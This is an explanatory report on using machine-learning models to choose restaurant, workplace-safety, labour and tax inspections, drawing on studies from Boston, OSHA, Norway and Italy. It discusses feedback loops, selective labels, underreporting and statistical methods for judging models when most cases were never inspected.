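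Altenburger and Ho (2019), in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry*, found that this result depended on which inspections the original test used. That test covered only 612 inspections, half with very high penalty scores and half with a score of zero. Leaving out the inspections in between made the task much easier. The zero-score half also came from a list sorted by restaurant, so it included many repeat inspections of the same places, and the model could do well by recognising words particular to them.

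| Inspections used | Accuracy from review words | Accuracy from past inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Original 612 | 83% | 72% |
| Clean inspections drawn at random | 69% | 71% |
| All 13,000 or so | 62% | 67% |

The last row is the average of the accuracy for restaurants with severe violations and the accuracy for those without. When Altenburger and Ho predicted the full range of inspection scores instead, reviews added nothing significant to what the health department already knew.

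Reviews and complaints can also bring customers' prejudices into enforcement. In Kang and colleagues' model, words such as "Vietnamese", "Thai" and "Mexican" predicted violations, as did "American" and "pizza", while "German" and "Belgian" predicted clean kitchens. Ho and Altenburger found that using consumer data to target inspections can disproportionately harm Asian restaurants, and they warn that "private bias should not find a backdoor to public enforcement". Chicago left complaint inspections out of its training data to avoid such bias. Research elsewhere had found that people were more likely to report illness from restaurants serving Asian food than from those serving American food.

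Such a bias does more harm when it affects the inspection results a model learns from as well as its inputs. If reviews are only inputs and inspectors visit every restaurant, the results can show that unfair complaints don't predict violations, and retraining will reduce their weight. But if complaints lead to extra inspections, restaurants that customers distrust will build up longer records of violations even if they are no dirtier than others.

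INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors* (2026) describes a study of New York City restaurants, *Consumer Reviews and Regulation*, which found that online reviews reveal problems customers can experience directly, such as pests and spoiled food, but reveal little about less visible problems. A model that relied on reviews alone would therefore tend to overlook kitchens whose staff rarely wash their hands.

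### Boston tests whether inspectors follow the model

Boston held a public competition for an algorithm to predict restaurant violations from Yelp data and past inspections. *Crowdsourcing City Government* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than 700 people signed up and 23 submitted final algorithms. The organisers tested these on 364 inspections done after the deadline.

Boston gives minor violations one point, major ones two and severe ones five. The 364 inspections during the test found violations worth 3,604 points. The researchers estimated that, with the same number of inspections, the winning algorithm would have found 5,406 points, or 50% more, and the runner-up 32% more. But the algorithms could choose restaurants that nobody had inspected during the test, so these estimates rely partly on predictions for those restaurants.

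*How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) reports a field test from February and March 2016 that compared three ways of choosing restaurants within each of Boston's neighbourhoods. The first was the inspectors' own ranking, the second ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations, and the third used the runner-up algorithm from the competition, which also drew on Yelp data. The city mixed the top choices from all three in random order and gave each inspector a combined list.

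| Method | Average violation points per inspection | Share of its top 20 choices that inspectors visited |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' own ranking | 8.2 | 61% |
| Average of past violations | 12.2 | 32% |
| Competition algorithm | 12.7 | 31% |

Both algorithms' picks turned up about 50% more violations than the inspectors' own. The competition algorithm did little better than the simple average, which fits Altenburger and Ho's finding about Yelp. However, the test was too small to rule out a sizeable difference. Both algorithms were more likely than inspectors to pick restaurants that served what the researchers call ethnic cuisine. Since the simple average used no Yelp data, leaving out reviews would not have removed this pattern.

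Inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices as their own, so the results still suffer from selective labels, meaning that nobody knows what inspectors would have found at the restaurants they skipped. If those were restaurants they knew to be clean, the test would overstate how well the algorithms did. The restaurants they visited ranked about equally high on each list, which is some reassurance but does not rule out this bias.

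Inspectors most often explained their choices by saying that the algorithms ignored travel distance. But in the 2022 version of the study, Glaeser and colleagues found that a restaurant chosen by an algorithm was often closer than the one the inspector visited next. They also found little evidence that inspectors prioritized overdue visits or more serious violations.

Inspectors who ignore the model do provide some unplanned exploration, but without known inclusion probabilities by which the city could weight the results.

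### What health departments do with such models

The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a model food code but leaves states and local governments to adopt and enforce it. *Open Problems in (Un)fairness of the Retail Food Safety Inspection Process* describes how these governments differ in what they count as a violation and how often they inspect. An AI model trained in one city may therefore learn from labels that mean something different in another.

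Labels can also change within a city. In July 2018 Chicago adopted a new food code with different categories of violation, so older inspection results no longer matched new ones. Kannan and colleagues suggested converting the old categories into the new ones, because inspectors visited some businesses only every year or two and new data would take time to build up. Their evaluation of the model covers only the period before the change.

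Few departments have kept using sophisticated models. Glaeser and colleagues interviewed 29 departments for the 2022 version of their study. Seven used some form of algorithm to guide inspections, and all of those that had tried more sophisticated methods had returned to simpler ones. At one department, 39% of the 36 inspectors never used the algorithm's recommendations. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, draws on interviews with 55 departments and also concludes that better predictions did not lead to better decisions in the pilot.

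Departments that didn't use algorithms mostly said they lacked the data or technical skill, but all 29 had past inspection results, which were enough for Boston's simple average. Such an average can also make a restaurant look unhygienic because its inspectors were strict. Ranking restaurants within each neighbourhood, as Boston did, reduces this problem where the same inspectors have visited most of the restaurants there.

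## What do workplace safety inspections show about choosing the right target?

Tax and restaurant models mostly predict what an auditor or inspector will find. A workplace safety agency also wants to prevent injuries, and the most dangerous workplace isn't always the one where an inspection prevents the most injuries. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compared these two targets using a programme in which OSHA chose some inspections at random.

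### How a shortage of inspectors created a lottery

The programme, Site-Specific Targeting (SST), sends inspectors to workplaces that report high injury rates. In the years the researchers studied, OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year in hazardous industries. It put about 3,500 with the highest rates on a primary list and about 7,000 with the next-highest on a secondary list. In 2008, for example, a workplace went on the primary list if, for every 100 full-time workers, it had reported at least 11 injuries in 2006 that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer, or at least nine that led to time off.

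Many local offices couldn't inspect every workplace on their lists. An office entered the number of visits it could manage, and OSHA's software drew that many workplaces at random. If the office finished early, the software drew more. OSHA used the draw only to ration its inspectors, but it also created two groups, the workplaces drawn and those left out, that differed only by chance.

Johnson and colleagues used the lists from 2001 to 2010 in the 29 states that OSHA regulates directly. They left out offices that had inspected almost all or almost none of a list, as well as workplaces that were ineligible or had doubtful data. This left 16,141 cases, counting a workplace once for each year it was listed, of which the lottery had picked 6,977. They compared the number of serious injuries, meaning those that kept someone off work, between the picked and unpicked cases over the year of the draw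 and the next four years.

Four years after the lottery, inspectors had visited 78% of the workplaces it picked and 28% of the others, some of which were picked in later lotteries. Being picked reduced serious injuries by about 3.5%. After adjusting for who was actually inspected, the researchers estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They value the prevented injuries at roughly $125,000, about 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

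The 3.5% estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, from the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, gives a more cautious reading. It uses the analysis that the researchers had specified in advance, covers four years instead of five and doesn't adjust for inspections in the comparison group. It estimates that each inspection prevented 0.8 serious injuries, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if inspections had no effect. But at the researchers' value of about $53,500 per injury, preventing even 0.8 injuries would be worth 12 times the average inspection's cost of $3,400.

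Other evidence on the programme is mixed. Workplaces just above the cut-offs for the lists had about 7% fewer serious injuries the next year than those just below, which supports the finding that inspections help. The Labor Department commissioned a separate trial with 2,520 worksites, which Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016) describe in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*. The trial found no significant effect, but it could rule out only reductions of more than 40% in the injury rate, so it can't distinguish a 9% reduction from none.

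### Where injuries are high and where a visit prevents them

Suppose an inspection would reduce serious injuries over the next five years from 20 to 19 at factory A and from 12 to 9 at factory B. An agency that targets risk will inspect A and prevent one injury, while an agency that targets preventable harm will inspect B and prevent three.

Let Y(0) be the number of injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, Y(1) the number it would have with one, and Z what the agency's records contain about it. The two targets are then:

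risk = E[Y(0) | Z]

preventable harm = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | Z]

Johnson and colleagues predicted risk with a combination of several machine-learning methods, trained on workplaces that the lottery had not picked. They predicted preventable harm with a causal forest, which averages many decision trees that group workplaces by how much difference inspections made. They trained both models on a random half of the cases, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 250 different splits. The inputs included past injuries, industry, size, location and earlier inspections.

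They then estimated what would have happened if OSHA had made the same number of inspections but chosen the workplaces differently. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results:

| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 times |
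| Largest predicted effect of an inspection | 2.2 times |

The paper's abstract says, more loosely, that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by targeting preventable harm, and nearly that many by targeting risk. Either approach would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade.

Most of the gain came without machine learning. Conversable Economist suggests that a four-year record works better because a single bad year can put an otherwise safe workplace on OSHA's list. Workplace size is probably another reason, since SST ranks workplaces by injury rate, whereas the risk model predicts the number of injuries. A plant with 1,000 workers and six injuries per 100 workers has 60 injuries a year, while a workshop with 50 workers and 12 injuries per 100 has six. SST would rank the workshop higher, but a 9% reduction would prevent about five injuries a year at the plant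 and one every two years at the workshop. Ranking by the number of injuries therefore prevents more injuries overall, but it means fewer visits to small workplaces where each worker may be in more danger.

The small difference between 2.1 and 2.2 isn't good evidence that targeting preventable harm is better. When the researchers looked only at the lists from 2007 to 2010, targeting risk did slightly better, though the difference was well within the margin of error. The two targets probably gave similar results because workplaces with many injuries also have many to prevent. If every inspection prevented the same percentage of injuries, both targets would pick exactly the same workplaces.

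That won't hold everywhere. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) describes a field experiment on reminding students to renew their financial aid. It concludes that relying on predictions without an experiment "could have led to a bad policy". An agency can't assume that the riskiest cases are also the ones it can help most.

### Why preventable harm is hard to learn without a lottery

An agency can't observe the same factory over the same five years both with and without an inspection. It has to compare inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, and the comparison is misleading if the two groups differed before the inspections.

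Suppose 100 workplaces look identical in the agency's records, but half are badly managed and have ten injuries a year each, while the other half are well managed and have four each. An inspection prevents one injury a year at a badly managed workplace and none at a well-managed one. Workers' complaints lead inspectors to 40 badly managed workplaces and ten well-managed ones. The inspected workplaces then average eight injuries and the others 5.2, so each inspection appears to cause 2.8 injuries.

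If a lottery had instead sent inspectors to 25 workplaces of each kind, the averages would have been 6.5 and seven injuries. The difference of half an injury is the true average effect. The agency doesn't need to know which workplaces are badly managed, because the lottery spreads them evenly between the two groups, apart from chance differences.

The cut-offs for OSHA's lists allow a similar comparison, but only for workplaces close to them. Another option is to limit how much hidden differences are assumed to matter. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) assume that traits missing from the records can multiply or divide a workplace's odds of inspection by at most some number Λ. If the records suggest a 50% chance of inspection and Λ is 2, the true chance lies between 33% and 67%. Their method then picks the targeting rule with the best worst-case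 result within such limits. Someone still has to choose Λ, and in one of their applications, to job training, they used a randomised experiment to help choose it.

Even with a lottery, predictions of preventable harm are harder to check than predictions of risk. Johnson and colleagues could compare predicted injuries with the injuries that uninspected workplaces later reported, and the model explained about 68% of the variation in cases not used to train it. They couldn't check the predicted effect of an inspection on an individual workplace this way, so they could only test whether inspections prevented more injuries on average in groups where the model predicted they would.

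### How far injury reports break the loop

Employers' reports help keep a risk model out of a feedback loop because they arrive whether or not inspectors visit. But OSHA's goal allowed up to three years between surveys of an eligible workplace, so the reports might have been slow to correct a mistake.

The reports do much less to protect a model of preventable harm. Suppose OSHA used greedy selection and inspected only the workplaces where it expected a visit to prevent the most injuries. It would still receive injury reports from the rest, but would learn nothing new about how they respond to inspections. It would also inspect every workplace at the top of the list, leaving none there for comparison. To keep learning, OSHA would have to inspect a few low-ranked workplaces and skip a few high-ranked ones, choosing both at random.

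The original lottery covered only workplaces with high injury rates, so the results can't show how much inspections would achieve at workplaces that were never on the lists. Most workplaces with fewer than 40 employees weren't in the survey until 2009, when OSHA lowered the minimum to 20.

### What employers leave out

A model that learns from employers' reports can be wrong in a way that new reports don't correct. Suppose two factories each have 20 injuries a year, but one reports all of them and the other reports eight. The model predicts 20 injuries at the first factory and eight at the second. If both employers keep reporting as before, next year's reports will match the predictions.

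Johnson and colleagues give some reasons to trust the survey. A comparison with workers' compensation records in Minnesota found no systematic underreporting, and OSHA's audits of employers' records found low rates of misreporting. But studies of other surveys have often found underreporting, especially by small employers and of less serious injuries. Employers usually report acute injuries such as amputations accurately, but are more likely to miss conditions that develop slowly, such as carpal tunnel syndrome and hearing loss. A model trained on such reports may therefore underestimate the risk at workplaces that harm people gradually.

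Some injuries are missing from employers' records because workers don't report them. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviews 20 studies of this problem in the United States. Johnson and colleagues note that younger workers and workers in states with less generous compensation are less likely to report injuries.

Targeting workplaces by the injuries they report also gives employers a reason to report fewer. In the 2008 round, a factory with 200 full-time workers and 22 injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer had a rate of 11 per 100 workers, enough for the primary list. Leaving out one injury would have lowered the rate to 10.5 and moved the factory to the secondary list, as long as fewer than 18 of the injuries had led to time off. The regulator's offices started on the secondary list only after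 finishing the primary one.

If many employers had done this, reported rates would have bunched just below the cut-offs, but Johnson and colleagues found no sign of that. A cut-off would have been hard to aim for, because OSHA changed it most years and applied it to injuries from two years earlier. The result is reassuring about the old programme, but less so about a model that scores every workplace, because each unreported injury might lower the score a little. Employers could then gain from underreporting without visible bunching at any one point.

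Inspections can change reporting too. An inspector may make an employer keep fuller records, so reported injuries may rise even as real ones fall. When the researchers left out workplaces that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping, the estimated effect of being picked for inspection rose slightly, from 3.5% to 4%. An employer might also underreport injuries after an inspection to avoid another one, which would make inspections look more effective than they are. Counting only serious injuries, which are harder to hide, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

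More recent data have a larger gap. Between 2016 and 2020, an average of 59% of establishments failed to submit required yearly injury reports, according to a Labor Department inspector general's audit described in Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). OSHA couldn't tell whether a particular establishment had to report, so it couldn't effectively remind or cite those that failed to. A model trained on the reports would learn mostly from employers who comply with the reporting rule, who may well be more careful about safety too.

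Researchers can estimate how many injuries are missing by comparing two independent lists. If a government register contains 800 injuries, an insurer's files contain 500, and 400 appear in both, the register has captured 80% of the insurer's cases. If it captures the same share of all injuries, the true total is about 1,000. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021) applied this method to Sweden's national register and an insurer's records in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*. The method underestimates the total if injuries that reach one list are more likely to reach the other.

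A regulator could also rely less on injury reports and more on what its inspectors find. *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (The Regulatory Review, 2013) argued that targeting by injury rate sends OSHA to many firms that fully comply and misses dangerous ones that report inaccurately or haven't yet had a serious accident. Its author, a University of Pennsylvania researcher, was working with a team to combine the results of OSHA's 2008 and 2009 inspections with other warning signs, such as financial trouble. Using inspection results would make it harder for an employer to look safe by hiding injuries, but it would bring back the problem of selective labels, because OSHA has results only for the workplaces it inspected.

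### An earlier study in California

The same three researchers had already studied random inspections in California. They took their injury data from workers' compensation claims, which employers don't submit to the safety agency. CLEAR (2014), the Labor Department's research review service, considers these claims potentially more accurate than employers' survey answers.

| | California study | Federal study |
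|---|---|---|
| Period | Inspections from 1996 to 2006 | Target lists from 2001 to 2010 |
| Sample | 409 inspected businesses and 409 similar uninspected ones | 6,977 cases picked by lottery and 9,164 not picked |
| How the researchers formed the comparison group | Matched each inspected business with a similar one | Used workplaces on the same lists that the lottery passed over |
| Source of injury data | Workers' compensation claims | Employers' reports to OSHA |
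| Main result | 9.4% fewer claims over four years | 9% fewer serious injuries over five years |

Claims Journal's *Study* (2012) reports that the California businesses each had a single location and were in industries with high injury rates. The cost of their claims fell by 26%, much more than the number of claims did, which implies that the average claim cost about 18% less. ISHN's *OSHA Saves Lives and Jobs* puts the average saving at $355,000 per employer.

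Although California's agency chose these inspections at random, CLEAR doesn't count the study as a true randomised trial because the comparison depended on matching. The matched businesses had similar injury trends before the inspections, but other differences might have contributed to the result. Still, the drop in claims is hard to explain as a change in what employers told the safety agency, so the similar federal result looks less likely to be due to underreporting.

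### OSHA's current target lists

OSHA updated SST in May 2025. The programme now covers workplaces with 20 or more employees outside construction, and OSHA's *US Department of Labor updates inspection program* (2025) gives four grounds for selection:

- a high injury rate in 2023
- a rate that rose between 2021 and 2023 and was at least twice the private-sector average
- a rate far below the industry's average
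- no injury report for 2023

The last two groups help counter underreporting, because OSHA can still inspect an employer that reports suspiciously few injuries, or none. OSHA draws both groups at random, according to HIPAA Journal. Under the 2023 version of the programme, inspectors visited workplaces with low reported injury rates mainly to check their records, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. If OSHA recorded how many injuries these checks uncovered, it could estimate how much underreporting its other lists miss.

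OSHA still selects workplaces by their reported rates, not by predicted injuries or preventable harm. The programme is also small. Inspectors carried out 652 SST inspections between April 2023 and December 2024, according to National Law Review's *OSHA Issues Updated Guidance*, or about 370 a year. Between 2001 and 2010, OSHA assigned an average of about 2,800 workplaces a year to inspection under the programme in the states it regulates directly. At the recent pace, OSHA would need almost 19 years to inspect as many workplaces as the lottery picked in the federal study. Learning which kinds of workplace respond best to inspection takes an even larger sample than measuring the average effect.

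National Law Review also reports that SST inspections found more violations than other planned inspections outside construction, and treats this as evidence that the programme works. The higher hit rate suggests that the lists lead inspectors to worse workplaces, but it can't show whether the visits prevented more injuries.

The 2025 rules expire in May 2027 unless OSHA replaces them sooner (Currie, Watson and Trowbridge, *OSHA Issues Updated Guidance on Site-Specific Targeting Inspections*). In August 2026, OSHA extended a separate programme of warehouse inspections by five years (Occupational Health & Safety, *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance*, 2026). OSHA includes warehouses in that programme because of hazards common in their industry, so it can reach employers that report few injuries.

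OSHA's inspection records have their own problems. In September 2026, the inspector general warned that nearly 500 inspections of small employers over 14 months might have broken limits set by Congress. OSHA officials reviewed 27 of the files and attributed 23 of the apparent breaches to coding errors. A model trained on these records would be trained on the errors too.

### Norway learns from its own inspections

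Norway's Labour Inspection Authority comes closer to the classic feedback loop because it has used the results of its own inspections for machine learning. Dahl, Søberg and Eskov (2017) presented the approach in *Risk-based labour inspection by means of machine learning*. In *The future role of big data and machine learning*, the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, judges that the authority's tool appears to identify high-risk companies quite precisely.

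*A Dataset for Efforts Towards Achieving the Sustainable Development Goal*, by Flogard and Mengshoel, gives the results of 63,634 of the authority's inspections between 2012 and 2019. Flogard works for the authority. Because of underreporting, they doubt that injury records are a reliable guide for choosing inspections, and they use violations found by inspectors as the label instead. But inspectors usually visited a business because of a risk assessment, and the description of the data mentions no random visits.

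Inspectors found at least one violation in 74% of these inspections. Given one business with a violation and one without, the best model ranked the one with the violation higher 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers set the models to flag about half of the businesses, 84% of those the best model flagged had a violation. These figures imply that about 65% of the businesses it didn't flag had one too. A business with one minor breach also gets the same label as a business with a deadly hazard.

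Flogard and Mengshoel consider the share of flagged businesses with violations, in effect the hit rate, to be arguably the most important measure. They also cite earlier work showing that violations are far more common at organisations chosen by machine learning. Neither figure covers businesses that nobody inspected. The dataset averages about 8,600 inspections a year, while the authority oversees more than 220,000 enterprises, according to EU-OSHA's *Norwegian Labour Inspectorate's risk-based-strategy* (2024). Tip-offs and inspectors' judgement also influence which businesses the authority inspects, so some results probably come from businesses that a model would have passed over, though not from a random sample of them.

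The labels are also selective because inspectors work from one of 369 checklists. If an inspector checks a metal workshop's chemical records but not its machinery, the workshop may be recorded as compliant even if its machines are dangerous. Flogard, Mengshoel and colleagues later ran a field study of checklists built by machine learning, described in *Creating Explainable Dynamic Checklists via Machine Learning to Ensure Decent Working Environment*. If the authority trained such a system on its own inspection results, inspectors would collect no new answers to any question the system dropped, even at businesses they kept visiting.

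The Norwegian study *The effect of the Labour Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on compliance* compares home care services that were inspected, services that received only guidance, and a control group. Compliance was higher among the inspected services than in the control group, while guidance had no significant effect. The study measures compliance rather than injuries, but a comparison like this, with random assignment and enough services to compare different types, could help the authority learn where its inspections do the most good.

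## How can a selection model be judged when most cases were never inspected?

Any figure an agency calculates from past inspections, like the accuracy figures for Norway's model, covers only the cases that inspectors visited. Suppose a city has 1,000 restaurants, and customers have complained about 200 of them. Inspectors visit 80 of those 200 and 20 of the other 800, and the city compares their findings with a model's predictions.

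| | Restaurants | Inspected | In violation | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 200 | 80 | 28 (35%) | 8 (10%) |
| No complaint | 800 | 20 | 2 (10%) | 6 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 30 (30%) | 14 (14%) |

The model misjudges 14% of the inspected restaurants. But it does much worse on restaurants without complaints. These make up 80% of the city's restaurants but only 20% of the inspections, so the model's error rate across the city is probably higher.

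Retraining can widen this gap even while the error on inspected cases keeps falling, as in Valdrighi and colleagues' example of two types of business.

### Reweighting the inspections

The simplest correction weights each inspection by the number of restaurants it represents. An inspection represents 2.5 restaurants if the restaurant had a complaint and 40 if it did not. Weighting raises the model's estimated error rate from 14% to 26% and lowers the estimated prevalence of violations from 30% to 15%.

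When an agency draws cases at random, it knows these weights exactly. Here the city has to estimate them from its records, which works only if the records contain everything relevant that the inspectors knew. If inspectors chose the 20 restaurants without complaints because they were near the office, those 20 may represent the other 780 fairly well. If inspectors chose the 20 because of a smell from the kitchen, the other 780 are probably cleaner, and the estimate of 15% is too high.

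Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend the method to a model that one city has tested and another wants to use. Their formula amounts to:

error in the new city = average of [ r(x) × D / π(x) × L ] over all cases in the old city

Here x is what the records contain about a case, and r(x) is how common cases with those records are in the new city relative to the old one. D is 1 if inspectors visited the case and 0 if they didn't, π(x) is the chance that inspectors visit a case with those records, and L is the model's error on the case. If 40% of the new city's restaurants had complaints instead of 20%, the model's expected error rate there would be 22%.

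The formula also requires that restaurants with the same records have the same chance of a violation in both cities, and that every kind of restaurant had some chance of a visit in the old city. Greedy selection breaks the second condition, which the city can partly check in its data. But Ulichney and Coston point out that nobody can directly test whether the inspectors relied on unrecorded knowledge, because that would require the missing results.

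Their full method also predicts the model's error for each kind of case and uses the weighted results to correct that prediction. With simple statistical models, methods of this type give the right answer in large samples if either the weights or the predictions are right. In tests on hospital records, theirs came closer to the true error than methods that corrected only for missing outcomes or only for the change in population. This safeguard doesn't help with hidden knowledge, which makes both the weights and the predictions wrong.

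A single result can also change the estimate noticeably, as with the IRS's weighted samples. One more error among the 20 restaurants without complaints would raise the estimate from 26% to 30%.

### Comparing inspectors who make more and fewer visits

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method for bail decisions, called contraction, that allows for what judges knew but the data didn't record. It starts with the most lenient judge, who releases the most defendants and so provides the most outcomes to study. The model removes the defendants it rates riskiest from that judge's releases until the share of the caseload released matches a stricter judge's. The researchers then compare how many of the remaining defendants broke their bail conditions with how many of the stricter judge's did.

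The inspector who visits the most places is the equivalent of the lenient judge. Suppose a city randomly assigns 1,000 restaurants each to two inspectors, Ana and Ben. Ana has time for 300 visits and Ben for 100, and each decides where to go. The model ranks the 300 restaurants Ana visited without access to her findings, and the city looks up what she found at the 100 it ranked highest.

| | Visits | Violations found | Hit rate |
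|---|---|---|---|
| All of Ana's choices | 300 | 75 | 25% |
| The model's top 100 among Ana's choices | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Ben's choices | 100 | 30 | 30% |

In 100 visits each, Ana finds 45 violations using her judgement and the model, while Ben finds 30 using his judgement alone. If the two methods were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The city divided the restaurants at random, so only bad luck could have given Ben cleaner ones. The city also has an inspection result for every restaurant it counts, so it doesn't have to guess what Ana knew when she chose them.

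The test doesn't show how the model would perform alone, because the model ranked only restaurants that Ana thought worth visiting. If it ranked all 1,000, some of the 700 she skipped might come near the top. The method is also of little use where every inspector visits only a tiny share of sites.

Ana and Ben must also be equally good at finding violations and equally willing to record them. Chicago's food inspectors wouldn't qualify, because they differed widely in strictness and the city hadn't assigned them at random.

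If no inspector has made enough visits, experts can estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can prevent doctors from learning whether a patient would have recovered. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain and compares the model with experts' estimates for the others. A regulator could ask experienced inspectors to judge the files of businesses nobody has visited, but they might overlook the same ones they and their colleagues have always overlooked.

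### Italy's late audits

Random audits would remove much of the difficulty. *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025) uses data from years when Pakistan assigned its tax audits completely at random. Italy's tax agency chose its audits, so *Refining public policies with machine learning* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that the agency has five years to audit a return. The agency later audits some returns that it passed over at first, and those audits show what it would have found earlier.

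The researchers studied sole proprietors, a group with high rates of tax evasion. The data covered about 19 million returns for 2007 to 2012 and 257,701 audits. The agency audits about 2% of such returns. The researchers trained a random forest on 80% of the audited taxpayers and tested it on the other 20%.

For returns from 2007 to 2009, the researchers treated audits in the first three years as the agency's original choices and those in the fourth and fifth years as possible replacements. They removed the 10% of early audits with the lowest predictions and compared several ways of replacing them within the same local office. They used separate models for the evasion auditors detect and the amount taxpayers pay back on time.

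| Replacement for the least promising 10% of audits | Evasion detected | Evasion recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.1% | −2.8% |
| Audits with average results | +6.5% | +7.4% |
| Late audits with the highest predictions | +39% | +29% |
| Any returns with the highest predictions, audited or not | +83% | +65% |

The result in the first row is the most reliable, because the agency had audited every return that the model rejected. The 9% of audits that the model ranked lowest by what taxpayers would pay back recovered less on average than the roughly €1,700 that each audit cost. The model explained only 13% of the variation in detected evasion between returns, so it predicted individual results poorly, but it was still useful for identifying a group of low-yield audits.

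The 39% gain (38% in the 2022 working paper) is worth about €175 million a year in detected evasion. It implies that each replacement found over four times as much as the average early audit. The gain falls to 18% if each replacement has to come from the same income group as the return it replaces, so part of it comes from moving audits between income groups. A model that targets only detected evasion raises the amount recovered by just 10%, because large evaders often don't pay.

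The result depends on late audits being a fair guide to what the agency would have found if it had chosen differently in the first three years. This is plausible for the late-audited returns themselves, because their contents don't change after filing. Battaglini and colleagues also found that early and late audits uncovered similar amounts when the model's predictions were the same.

But the agency chose the late audits too. If it picked some of them because of tips that aren't in the data, identical-looking returns without a tip would probably yield less. The simulation doesn't test how well the model would do choosing freely among the roughly 98% of returns that the agency never audited. Moving the late audits forward also doesn't uncover anything new by itself, because they took place anyway. The full 39% would be extra money only if the agency could fill the gaps in its later programme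 with equally good returns.

The 83% figure treats the model's predictions for unaudited returns as if they were audit results, so any overestimate counts as revenue. Battaglini and colleagues call that figure speculative. The 44-point gap between it and the 39% figure is a reason for caution about studies that use a model both to choose cases and to supply the missing results.

### Settling for a range

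An agency that isn't willing to make such assumptions can still calculate the lowest and highest possible violation rates. In the city with 1,000 restaurants, inspectors visited 100 and found violations at 30. If none of the other 900 is in violation, the total is 30 restaurants, or 3%. If all of them are, the total is 930, or 93%. The range is 90 percentage points wide because inspectors left 90% of the restaurants unvisited, and it would be as wide in a city with a million restaurants if they visited the same share.

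To narrow the range, the city has to assume something about the restaurants it didn't visit. It could assume that they are no worse than those it did, which would lower the upper limit to 30%. Even this seemingly modest assumption would be false for an agency stuck in a feedback loop that sent its inspectors to the safer group.

Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, uses a limit on the odds instead. If 30% of inspected restaurants are in violation, the odds of a violation are 3 to 7. The agency assumes that the odds at uninspected restaurants differ from this by at most some factor Γ, in either direction. If p is the rate among inspected restaurants, the rate among the others then lies between:

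p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

| Assumption about the 900 uninspected restaurants | Their violation rate | Prevalence in the city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 3–93% |
| Odds differ by a factor of at most 3 | 13–56% | 14–54% |
| Odds differ by a factor of at most 2 | 18–46% | 19–45% |
| No worse than the inspected restaurants | 0–30% | 3–30% |
| Odds differ by a factor of at most 2, and no worse | 18–30% | 19–30% |
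| Same rate as the inspected restaurants | 30% | 30% |

Mansouri applies the limit separately to each group of cases with the same records. If the city applies a factor of 2 separately to restaurants with and without complaints, the range for prevalence becomes 10–23% instead of 19–45%. The new range contains the reweighted estimate of 15%, which the earlier one left out. The earlier calculation treated all restaurants alike, even though inspectors had concentrated on those with complaints, which were in violation more often.

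An agency can't estimate Γ from the data. It has to justify its choice of Γ with other knowledge, such as the results of a few extra inspections, or show how its conclusions change as Γ rises.

Ranges can also help an agency choose between models. Suppose a new model picks 100 restaurants. Inspectors have already visited 40 of them and found 24 violations, but nobody has visited the other 60. The new list's hit rate is therefore between 24% and 84%, compared with 30% for the old method. To show that the new list is better, the agency only has to argue that at least seven of the 60 unvisited restaurants are in violation, which is much easier to defend than an exact hit rate.

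### What an agency can certify

Some conclusions hold however the missing results would have turned out. Liu and colleagues look for such conclusions about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. They measure accuracy by the share of cases an algorithm classifies correctly, and fairness by how similar its flagging rates are for two groups. Their method checks whether an existing algorithm would be among the best available trade-offs under at least one possible set of missing results. If not, it constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing results are.

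This comparison can work even though the accuracy of both algorithms remains uncertain. If they treat an uninspected business the same way, its unknown result adds the same amount to both algorithms' error rates and can't affect which is better. Liu and colleagues need the same assumption as reweighting to trace the whole set of best trade-offs exactly or to use other measures. They were still developing software and practical applications in October 2026.

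Mansouri's method assesses a model's worst mistakes, which can be hidden in an average. An agency might care less about a model's typical error than about the few dangerous factories the model rates as almost certainly safe. The method measures tail risk, such as the average error among the worst 5% of predictions, and calculates the lowest and highest values that fit the records for a given Γ.

Suppose an agency inspects 25% of businesses and half of those are in violation. One model predicts that every business complies, and another predicts that none does. Each is wrong about half of the inspected businesses, so no number of records of this kind can show which model is more accurate overall. If all the uninspected businesses comply, the first model errs on 12.5% of all businesses and the second on 87.5%. If none complies, the figures are reversed. In either case, the better model is wrong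 in 25% of the worst half of its predictions, and the other is wrong in all of the worst half of its own.

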